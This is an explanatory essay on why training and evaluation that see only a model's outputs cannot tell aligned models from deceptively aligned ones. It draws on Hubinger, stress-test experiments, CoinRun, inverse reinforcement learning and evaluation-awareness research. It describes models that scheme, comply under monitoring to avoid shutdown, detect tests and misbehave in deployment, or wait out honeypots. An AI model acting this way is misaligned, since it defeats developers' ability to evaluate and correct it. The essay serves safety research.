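Hubinger says the "clean" version of his own account, in which training produces exactly one of the three classes, is "almost certainly false". He expects real models to be a complicated mess of motives, but thinks his analysis still applies to how much of each motive a model has. People are mixtures too. For example, they reward themselves with candy for doing homework, and they take antidepressants that alter the brain's reward system.

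*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a reason to expect mixtures of motives to disappear. A robot that pursued both A and B would sometimes go to B in training and lose reward, so training would push it towards wanting only A or towards complete deception. But this applies only to mixtures that reduce reward, and only if training continues long enough to remove them.

A model can have a mixture of motives without losing any reward if the motives operate in different contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model trained by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The model wanted to exploit the reward when writing code but behaved as intended in chat. They also cite Claude 3 Opus, which schemed only rarely, for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others. They point out that it may have cared about both values in every context. Different motives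 can also produce the same rewarded action within one context. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), when a model built to show signs of scheming complied under monitoring, it usually, but not always, did so to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from helping users.

Models with mixed motives can also earn the same training score as models with a single motive, as the mixed model did in the shape-and-colour example. But when a model's motives are mixed, assigning it to one class may not help much in predicting what it will do in a particular situation.

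### Do current language models have stable goals?

Cotra reports that people who are optimistic about alignment often doubt that advanced models will have long-term goals. They expect models to act more like tools, or out of habit, or with goals confined to one context. This doubt matters most for the deceptive class, because a deceptive model needs a goal that lasts from training into deployment, and a kludge does not.

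The evidence on values is mixed. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that language models' preferences shift substantially with deployment context, and far more than with the wording of a question or the order of its options. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another could change by a large factor, but the models' overall ranking of 50 outcomes from different areas of life stayed mostly the same.

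*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers across five runs to over half of the queries that asked them to predict the emoji in a tweet, although they were highly consistent in mathematics. This is weak evidence about goals, because two emojis may suit a tweet equally well and both models date from 2024.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at the mistakes of models that were current in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. They wanted to know whether the errors were systematic, as a wrong goal might produce, or random. They split the error into two parts and defined

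incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so its bias is 0 and its incoherence is 1. Both have the same average squared error. On exam questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models were not reliably more coherent.

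*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper switches between this technical sense of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion. The main experiment sorts questions by how much reasoning the models used on average, but questions that take more reasoning are usually harder too, so difficulty could explain the result. A model might also make random mistakes on a chemistry exam and still have a stable goal, and Hägele and colleagues accept that their method reveals little about hidden objectives.

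The best evidence on the other side comes from Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, who tested for one motive directly. They fine-tuned models on invented documents to change their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers. They then measured how often each model sided with the grader. Changing these beliefs changed the models' behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour depended at least partly on the reward they expected. The tendency to side with the grader generally increased during reinforcement learning.

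They also trained a version of the model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its reward. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33% in the original model and 86% in this version. Neither figure is close to 0 or 100%. A mixture of motives would produce this result, but the invented documents might also have only partly changed the models' beliefs.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that the misalignment of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, which doesn't require a goal that lasts beyond the present task. The evidence is weaker for the more durable goals that classic deception needs. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers it unproven that models can develop stable objectives that make undermining human control a lasting goal rather than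 a strategy for one context.

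## Why a signal that sees only outputs cannot choose

Researchers have not shown that current models have stable long-term goals, but the claim that output-only training cannot choose between motives does not depend on this. It applies to any two models that behave alike in training, whether they differ in their motives or only in their use of shape and colour. The argument has four steps:

1. An output-only signal depends only on the outputs that a model gives on its training inputs.
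2. Two models from different classes give the same outputs on those inputs.
3. The signal therefore has the same value for both models, so it cannot rank one above the other.
4. The two models give different outputs on some inputs in deployment, and the difference matters to the people who use them.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by logic alone. Step 4 explains why anyone should care about the tie.

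Better grading would not help the developers of the hospital model choose between the aligned model and the deceptive one. If they replaced their grader with a panel of doctors or a stronger AI model, the new grader would still read the same summary from both models and have to give both the same mark. Better grading is useful for removing models that write worse summaries, but the deceptive model's summaries are as good as the aligned model's.

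Many models pick their outputs at random according to the probabilities they compute, so one model can get different scores on two runs. Two such models have "the same outputs" if every possible output is as likely from one as from the other. One may still score higher by luck, but their expected scores are the same.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the argument in statistical form for tests of whether a model is aligned. Let θ be a hypothesis about what drives the model. For a given test, each hypothesis implies a probability distribution P_θ over the records that the test could produce. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent under that test if

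P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible record D.

No rule that uses only the record of a model's outputs can tell two hypotheses apart if each possible record is as probable under one as under the other. The rule's verdict depends only on the record, so each verdict is also equally probable under both. A test that passes an aligned model 95% of the time would also pass an equivalent deceptive model 95% of the time. At best, the test narrows the possibilities to a set of hypotheses that all predict the same records.

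To show that such a set can include a misbehaving model, Santos-Grueiro built one by ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. The model complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when a prompt with the same meaning lacked the signal. Santos-Grueiro trained it to do this on purpose, so the result shows that such models can exist but not how often normal training produces them.

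### The Bayesian version

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change someone's beliefs. For two models A and B and training data D, it is

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B) × P(D | A) / P(D | B).

The left side is the posterior odds, or how probable A is relative to B after seeing the data. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, or how probable A was relative to B before seeing the data. The second is the ratio of the likelihoods, which are the probabilities that A and B assign to the data. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the actual text, so equal losses mean equal likelihoods.

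If A and B give the same outputs on every training input, the likelihood ratio is 1 for each example, and multiplying the odds by 1 any number of times leaves them unchanged. Suppose we initially consider the colour-only model nine times as probable as the shape-only model. After a million training objects, the odds are still nine to one.

This applies to individual models. Data can at first shift the odds between classes of models, because a larger share of one class may fit. Suppose that shape-based and colour-based models start out equally probable as classes, but one in ten of the shape-based models fits the data and only one in a hundred of the colour-based models does (weighting each model by its prior probability). Once the data have ruled out every model that doesn't fit, the odds are ten to one in favour of shape. The remaining models all agree on the training distribution, so more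 data of the same kind won't change the odds further. Hubinger's three classes contain only models that already behave perfectly in training, so this shift has already happened.

The Bayesian version describes what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could learn from the data, although gradient descent does not calculate posterior odds. If this reasoner can't tell which of two tied models is the intended one, a developer who sees only the scores can't either.

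### Near-ties and small gaps

Exact ties are rare in practice because a language model's output is a long list of probabilities, and two networks that work differently inside will almost never agree on all of them. Step 2 is therefore an idealisation, and it matters how much goes wrong when it is only nearly true.

Very small differences can add up. Suppose that model A's loss is lower than model B's by 0.0001 nats per example, where a nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms. This means that A typically gives the correct answer a probability about 0.01% higher than B does, as with 50.005% against 50%. Over a million examples, the total is

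1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 nats, or 100 / ln 2 ≈ 144 bits.

Each bit doubles the odds, so 144 bits multiply them by about 3 × 10⁴³. Someone who initially thought A a billion times less probable than B would end up practically certain of A. Over a thousand examples, the same gap adds up to 0.1 nats and multiplies the odds by about 1.1. A developer with a short test may therefore be unable to distinguish two models that an ideal reasoner with a large dataset could easily tell apart.

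In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger also uses bits to measure how strongly training favours deceptive models for reasons other than their score. He says that developers could probably overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits, that 10,000 bits might require fundamental changes to training, and that nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A gap of 0.0001 nats per example in favour of the aligned model would overcome 10 bits after about 70,000 examples and 10,000 bits after about 70 million. Neither number of examples is large for language models, which train on trillions of words.

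When two models differ slightly in average loss, the wrong one might have the lower loss, in which case more data would make matters worse. Gradient descent also follows the average loss, and a gap of 0.0001 in that average stays the same size however many examples there are. The gap might slowly push the weights in one direction over a long training run, but random differences between batches could hide it. An output-only signal can therefore help choose between nearly tied models, but only if one kind of motive reliably produces better behaviour than the other.

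### Parents who care and parents who seek pleasure

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson considered a similar question about people in *Unto Others* (1998). Some philosophers hold that everyone ultimately wants only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. On this view, a parent feeds a crying child because the crying distresses the parent and feeding will stop it. Others hold that people can also want someone else to do well for that person's sake, and that a parent may feed the child simply because the child is hungry.

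Both parents feed the child, so we can't tell their motives apart by watching them. Natural selection seems to have the same limitation as an output-only signal, because it depends on whether children survive, and a fed child survives equally well whatever the parent's motive.

Sober and Wilson answer that the two motives don't lead to feeding equally reliably. The parent who cares about the child only has to notice that the child is hungry. The pleasure-seeking parent must also feel distressed by the hunger and believe that feeding the child is the best way to feel better, so this motive can fail in more ways. On some nights that parent may feel no distress, or may decide that earplugs would work just as well.

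If both parents notice the child's hunger 99% of the time, and the pleasure-seeking parent's extra steps also succeed 99% of the time, the caring parent feeds the child on 99% of occasions and the other on about 98%. You would have to watch for a long time to see the difference, but it could affect how many children survive over many generations, just as a tiny gap in loss adds up over many examples. Sober and Wilson think evolution is more likely to have produced parents with both motives than purely pleasure-seeking ones, because a parent with both has two routes to feeding the child, but they don't conclude that people are purely altruistic.

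Stich (2007), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, objects that the argument relies on an unstated assumption about how the human mind produces action, and that research in cognitive science suggests this assumption may be wrong. The assumption would fail, for example, if evolution had given parents a built-in belief that helping their child brings relief, and no experience could weaken that belief. The extra step would then almost never fail, so the two parents would be about equally reliable. To tell which motive works better, we need to know how often each step fails as well as how many steps there are.

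### Does pretending cost a deceptive model any score?

A deceptively aligned model also needs more steps than an aligned one to arrive at good behaviour, because it first has to work out that behaving well will serve its own goal. If Sober and Wilson's reasoning applied here, the deceptive model would make slightly more mistakes, and enough training data would distinguish it from an aligned one.

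The model could make mistakes in at least two ways. It might wrongly conclude that training was over and pursue its own goal too early. It might also have too little computation left for the task, because a network has a fixed number of layers and deciding whether to comply uses some of their capacity.

Hubinger accepts that the deceptive model needs more computation, at least a couple of extra steps of reasoning. But this lowers the model's score only if computation is scarce. A model with spare layers could do the extra steps and still write a perfect summary.

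Developers could try to penalise the extra steps directly. If a model writes out its reasoning, they can deduct points for length while still scoring only outputs. This would lower the score of a deceptive model that wrote down its plans. However, Hubinger points out that a deceptive model can write whatever makes it look good, and that the deceptive part of its reasoning could happen inside the network without appearing in the text.

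Hubinger's main reply is that a deceptive model has an advantage of its own, because it uses everything it knows about what its developers want and so performs as well as its understanding of the training process allows. He returns to the duckling that follows the first thing it sees. Suppose a corrigibly aligned model has a similar flaw in its pointer and later learns that the developers wanted it to follow its real mother. This knowledge doesn't change its goal, so it keeps following the wrong thing and losing score until training corrects the pointer. A deceptive model with the same knowledge would switch to the mother at once, because its strategy is to do what training rewards.

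In *Unto Others*, the direct motive is the child's welfare, which is close to what selection rewards, so making the motive depend on the parent's feelings can only add errors. The opposite can happen during training, because a model's direct motive may be a poor approximation of what the developers want, and reasoning about what training rewards can then remove errors.

An example with invented numbers shows how the balance might shift. Suppose both models know what the developers want in 99.5% of cases, but the aligned model's own goal is still slightly wrong and gives the right output in only 98%. If the deceptive model's extra reasoning works 99.5% of the time, that model gives the right output in about 99% of cases and scores higher. Later, training corrects the aligned model's goal until it gives the right output in 99.5% of cases, and the aligned model moves ahead. But the deceptive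 model's remaining mistakes lower its score, so training reduces them too, and the gap shrinks again.

Hubinger doesn't measure either effect, so we don't know which model would be ahead at a given point in training. He assumes extremely thorough training, which makes a tie more plausible because neither model would have many mistakes left to correct. With less thorough training the scores would probably differ, but either model could score higher. A developer could tell from the scores which model made fewer mistakes, but not whether that model was the aligned one.

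### The weight update does depend on internals

Step 1 is true of the score by definition. But training also involves the weight update that developers compute from the score, and that update depends on the network's weights.

For example, the outputs of the two networks fine-tuned earlier on the object (1, 3) had matched for every object, but one step of training moved their outputs for the reversed object in opposite directions.

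Training can have a strong tendency to produce one model rather than another with the same outputs, as with the networks that learned colour when shape would have fitted equally well. "Cannot choose" therefore does not mean that training is equally likely to produce either model.

If training tends to favour one of two tied models, the score is not the source of that tendency. The two networks moved apart because only one of them already had the colour value in its hidden layer, which has nothing to do with which network the developer wanted. The update uses the error, the input and the current weights. The developer's intention affects the update only through the target, and tied models match the targets equally well. The update might happen to favour the intended model, but we would need to know how training works, not just the scores, to predict this.

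Once a deceptive model behaves perfectly, updates no longer change its goal. Hubinger's only exception is regularisation, which usually means that developers add a penalty for large weights to the loss. This penalty depends directly on the weights, so the training signal no longer depends only on outputs. Likewise, if an aligned model already does exactly what its developers want, becoming deceptive would not improve its score, so the score does not push it towards deception.

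A language model's weights keep moving slightly during training even when its average loss is as low as possible. The model still often assigns a low probability to the actual next word, so individual batches produce updates that cancel out only on average. These updates depend on the network's internals as well as its outputs, and might gradually turn one model into another with the same average loss.

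None of this helps a developer who picks among finished models by their test scores. Picking a model doesn't update its weights, so this method can't distinguish between models with the same outputs.

### Working backwards from behaviour to a goal

If the score can't choose the right goal, developers might hope to infer a model's goal afterwards from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning studies this problem by looking for a reward that would explain the behaviour.

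Many rewards explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this "degeneracy". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero for everything. This reward fits anything an agent could do, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

A less extreme case is a robot in a hallway that always goes to the kitchen, though it could also go to the garden or stay where it is. Here are four rewards it might be pursuing.

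| Reward | Kitchen | Garden | Stay | Best choice | Best choice if the kitchen is locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Kitchen | Garden |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0 | Kitchen | Garden |
| C | 1 | −5 | 0 | Kitchen | Stay |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any | Any |

All four are consistent with what the robot does. The difference between A and B is harmless, because B is A multiplied by ten and leads to the same choices everywhere. The difference between A and C shows only when somebody locks the kitchen. Until then, we can't tell whether the robot likes the garden or avoids it, however many times we watch it go to the kitchen.

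Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This would favour C over A, since the kitchen beats the next best option by 1 under C and by only 0.1 under A. The robot's behaviour doesn't support this preference, which comes from the rule Ng and Russell added.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward, even when the data is unlimited. If an agent behaves optimally and sometimes takes every action tied for best, its behaviour reveals which actions are best in each situation it visits and very little else. This rules out the zero reward, because a robot with that reward would sometimes go to the garden or stay in the hallway, but it does not separate A, B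 and C. In situations the agent never visits, the reward could be almost anything, as long as it is not so high that the agent would have gone there.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if we only want to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment, but it becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose that opening a box yields a coin half the time and a stamp half the time. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for either will value the box at 1. So will an agent that gets 2 for a coin and nothing for a stamp, and one that gets −8 for a coin and 10 for a stamp. All three are therefore equally likely to open the box. If the box later contains only coins, it is worth 1 to the first agent, 2 to the second and −8 to the third.

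Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action has different consequences in training and deployment, a reward that fits the training behaviour perfectly can give that action any average value in deployment. The proof requires the reward to depend on the action's outcome, as it does with the coins and stamps. If the reward depends only on the situation and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

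An imperfect agent can reveal more about its goals than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues also consider agents that sometimes choose worse actions, but less often than better ones. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value (times a constant, set to 1 here). In the hallway, such a robot would go to the garden about 40% of the time with reward A and about 0.2% of the time with reward C. Its mistakes show how it ranks the options that a perfect robot never takes. A model that performs perfectly in training makes no such mistakes for observers to learn from.

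Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents whose choices are partly random in a similar way. They show that watching one pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Locking the kitchen is a simple example of changing the environment.

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions and what consequences those actions have. A deceptive model could make the second assumption false. The robot described earlier goes to corner A during training so that it can keep its goal of reaching corner B. An observer who doesn't know that training could change this goal would see the robot pass up every chance to go to B, and would wrongly rule out reaching B as its goal.

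## How far wider testing separates the classes

Developers can try to distinguish models that behave alike on the training distribution by testing them on inputs from outside it. Similarly, an observer can't tell whether a robot likes the garden by watching it go to the kitchen, but can find out by locking the kitchen and seeing where it goes.

In the shape-and-colour example, one new object is enough. Suppose that the developer wants the model to go by shape and adds the reversed object (1, −3) to the training data with a target of 1. Zero loss now requires

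w₁ + 3w₂ = 1
w₁ − 3w₂ = 1,

and only the shape-only weights (1, 0) satisfy both equations. A developer who had colour in mind would give the same object a target of −1, which leaves only the colour-only weights (0, 1/3). The score can now pick out the intended model because the new target carries information that the old data lacked, namely which feature the developer meant.

It matters which object the developer adds. The object (1, 3.1) with a target of 1 separates the models in principle, but the colour-only model outputs 1.033 on it, for a loss of only 0.0006. On the reversed object, the same model has a loss of 2. New inputs separate the models best where their outputs differ most, and finding those inputs usually requires some idea of how the wrong model works.

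Developers can use such inputs in two ways, both of which still rely on outputs alone. They can run a stress test, where they check the model's outputs without changing its weights, or do adversarial training, where they add the inputs to the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. One compares a model's accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types. Another measures accuracy on inputs that differ from the training data in a particular way, such as blurred photographs. The third, a contrastive test, changes one detail of an input, such as "man" to "woman" in a sentence, and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

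### Fifty image classifiers with the same score

In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of the widely used image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They repeated the experiment with thirty copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million images, and varied the seed only during fine-tuning.

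They then tested the copies on damaged versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that other researchers had collected by a different method. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
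| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread between copies was about 24 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, which is evidence that they were tied. Since only the seed differed, the ordinary score must not have determined this part of their behaviour. All the copies also did much worse on pixelated images, but this alone doesn't show a tie, because they might all have learned the same flawed rule.

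The larger model was more accurate on every test, but its copies' scores still varied, and on images with altered contrast they varied more than the ResNet-50 copies' scores did. Picking the copy with the highest accuracy on ordinary photographs would not have helped much either. For ResNet-50, the rank correlation between that accuracy and accuracy on ObjectNet was 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero.

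These classifiers tie only in score, and their outputs differ. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs on average. They disagreed on 24.5% of the ordinary photographs that show the kinds of object found in ObjectNet, and on 50.9% of the photographs in ObjectNet itself.

Medical models showed a similar pattern. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of new images did not easily explain the difference. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions varied more than expected on one skin type, though D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory. D'Amour and Heller note that both models had been validated only on randomly held-back data. Medical reporting guidelines already include testing on data from a new setting, which is called external validation.

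D'Amour and colleagues trained a hundred copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge how similar two sentences are. They then had each copy compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between the difference in the two similarity scores and the share of women in each occupation was 0.7 in some copies and only 0.3 in others. Yet all the copies did about equally well on the original task, so accuracy did not require a strong association between gender and occupation.

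### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a hundred copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

On held-back examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples, so their outputs were much more alike than those of the ResNet-50 copies.

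A model can often get the right answer in this task by saying yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested the copies on sentences for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On examples of this type, accuracy ranged from 0%, for copies that followed the shortcut every time, to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the test didn't show that any copy had reliably learned the intended rule.

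The copies behaved fairly consistently on five of the stress test's six main categories of example, so a developer who had tested only those five would have seen little sign of the tie.

Later work found an internal difference that matched the behavioural one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntax and the others as treating a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. It also reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are low-loss regions of weight space with higher loss between them. The stress test had therefore separated the models by a difference in their weights that the ordinary score did not show.

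These experiments are several years old, and their exact figures may not hold for current models. The largest version of BERT has 340 million weights, while the largest current models have hundreds of billions. Anyone who can train several copies of a model can still use the same method to check whether the copies behave differently on new inputs.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the video-game agent that went right instead of collecting the coin. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent earned the same reward whether it had learned to reach the coin or to go right.

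When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent kept its skill at avoiding obstacles but generally pursued the wrong goal, ignoring the coin and running to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), compared a trained agent with a simple program that cycled between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the program in 55.50%. The trained agent could have done slightly better because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

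New training inputs largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to pursue the coin if just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one in training.

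The fix was harder in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. The agent learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese was always there. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent did better in fully random mazes, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was.

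A second maze had almost the same design as the shape-and-colour example. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which the red line was in its way. As in that example, the training reward doesn't determine whether this is a mistake.

A stress test that rules out one explanation of a model's behaviour can leave others. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, they learned that the CoinRun agent wasn't simply after coins, but it might have been heading right or heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. They had to run further experiments to separate these two explanations, and the results favoured "go right".

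### Wide competence reveals what a model knows

Two theorems show that behaviour across enough situations does determine something internal. They concern the model's knowledge of its environment.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, that does not itself affect the environment. If the agent still makes the best decision after each of many different changes to the environment, an observer can use its decisions to work out a causal model, which specifies which things affect which others and how strongly. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the environment. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the recovered model has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

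A simplified example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. A stallholder sells either ice cream or soup each day, and earns 1 for ice cream on a hot day or soup on a cold day, and nothing otherwise. The stallholder knows how often days are naturally hot, but the observer doesn't. Suppose the observer can make any day hot with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural frequency of hot days is p, the chance of a hot day becomes

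q + (1 − q) × p.

The stallholder should switch from soup to ice cream when this chance passes one half. If the switch happens at q = 0.2, the observer can solve 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5 to get p = 0.375.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as n steps, such as "reach the engineer, then raise the alarm". Its probability of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ (delta) is its failure rate. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be an observer's estimate of it from the agent's choices. Then the observer can find an estimate with

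|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, and about 0.0105 if it can handle goals with 5,001.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. For instance, a lever might open a door with some unknown probability. We tell the agent to aim for either "more than k openings in 100 pulls" or "k openings or fewer", and repeat this for different values of k. If the agent picks the first option for every k up to 69 and the second from 70 onwards, the lever must work about 70% of the time.

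The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can observe and reach every state, and that it never chooses its actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee above empty, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The result doesn't extend to agents that aim only at the immediate effect of their next action. Such an agent can behave perfectly without knowing these probabilities, and no method could recover them from its choices.

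Both theorems assume that the model's goal is known, so they don't show that behaviour can reveal the goal as well as the model's picture of the world. Under a different goal, the same behaviour implies a different picture of the world. Suppose that ice cream on a hot day earned the stallholder 2 instead of 1. It would then be best to switch when the chance of heat passed one third, and a switch at q = 0.2 would mean that p is about 0.17.

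Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems, which also require two of behaviour, goal and world model to find the third. Planning works out behaviour from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from behaviour and a world model. Their method works out a world model from behaviour and a goal.

An observer who could set the chance that each day is hot rather than cold could also learn the payoffs, by finding the exact chance at which the stallholder switches. But this would reveal only the payoffs that the stallholder acts on during the experiment. A deceptively aligned model that follows every instruction in testing shows the same competence as an aligned one, so the method would extract the same world model from both. Hubinger likewise assumes in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that all three of his classes have essentially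 the same world model, because they all need it to do well.

### Models that recognise tests

The reversed object exposes the colour-only model because that model cannot detect the test and switch to shape. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it uses cues that somebody is testing it, could detect a test and change its behaviour in a similar way.

Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about whether an evaluation is taking place, such as a standard phrase at the start of a prompt. The definition doesn't refer to thoughts or intentions. A model may depend on the signal strategically, or only because its good behaviour is fragile and breaks down without familiar wording, and the two cases look the same during the evaluation.

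Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluators see the model's behaviour on only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour can depend on cues that are correlated with the evaluation.
3. Two different hypotheses about what drives the model predict the same behaviour throughout the evaluation but different behaviour elsewhere.

So no test that uses only behaviour from this evaluation can tell the two hypotheses apart. Santos-Grueiro stresses that this is not a universal impossibility result, and that evaluations are still useful for finding failures and showing what a model does under the tested conditions.

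The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, because an evaluation cannot separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in it, whether or not either model recognises tests. The shape-only and colour-only models satisfy this assumption until someone shows them a reversed object. Evaluation awareness makes the assumption harder to break with further testing. A developer can add new kinds of object until one exposes the colour-only model, but a model that recognises tests may also behave well on each new test.

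A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how large the hidden difference can be. Agents cross a grid with lava on some squares. Guardrails surround the bridge over the lava in every test layout, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't.

| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in deployment |
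|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Even 100,000 test runs per agent did not separate them. The evaluators could easily fix this here by removing the guardrails from some test layouts, but real evaluators may not know which cue the model is using.

If they could remove every cue, a model would have to behave the same way in testing and deployment, because it could not tell which it was in. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound for the cases in between. Let I be the information, in nats, that the model's observations carry about whether it is in testing or deployment, when the two are equally likely. Then

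difference in behaviour ≤ √(2I),

where the difference is the largest gap, between testing and deployment, in the probability of any set of actions. Suppose that a model can guess which situation it is in only 55% of the time. That corresponds to about 0.005 nats, so the probability of any action can differ by at most about 10 percentage points.

This is reassuring about frequent misbehaviour but much less so about rare disasters. Suppose that one deployment input in 10,000 contains an unmistakable sign that the situation is real, and that no test input does. The average information is then less than 0.00004 nats, which limits the difference in behaviour to under one percentage point. But a model could still misbehave every time the sign appeared.

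Evaluators can fake many signs of deployment, such as the style of real users' requests. They will find it harder to fake an opportunity to do real harm. For example, if a model can check whether money has moved between two bank accounts, evaluators have to move real money or deceive the model about the transfer.

How often current models recognise tests is an empirical question. Santos-Grueiro cites earlier reports that language models adapt their behaviour when they are being assessed, but does not measure how often the most capable models do so. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to switch behaviour on a signal. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the signal, the model gave the intended response in only 15.9% of cases, largely because most answers no longer had the right format. A crude ability to recognise tests can therefore depend on exact wording. A more capable model might respond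 to the meaning of the prompt instead, and rewording would then make little difference.

### Retraining a model that fails a test

Hubinger expects wider testing to catch some deceptive models, at least at first. Developers could use honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that seem safe to take. He recommends this, partly because researchers could study any model they caught. But he expects honeypots to stop working as models get better at recognising them.

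If a model fails a honeypot test, developers can train it to behave well in the honeypot. Hubinger says this could make the model less deceptive, or it could make the model better at hiding its deception.

Suppose that a deceptive model misbehaves whenever it is at least 90% sure that it is in deployment. Its developers build a honeypot so convincing that the model is 92% sure it is in deployment, and it misbehaves. They then retrain the model until it passes. Training may have replaced the model's goal, or the model may now wait until it is 95% sure. Both possible models behave identically in the honeypot, so they get the same retraining score.

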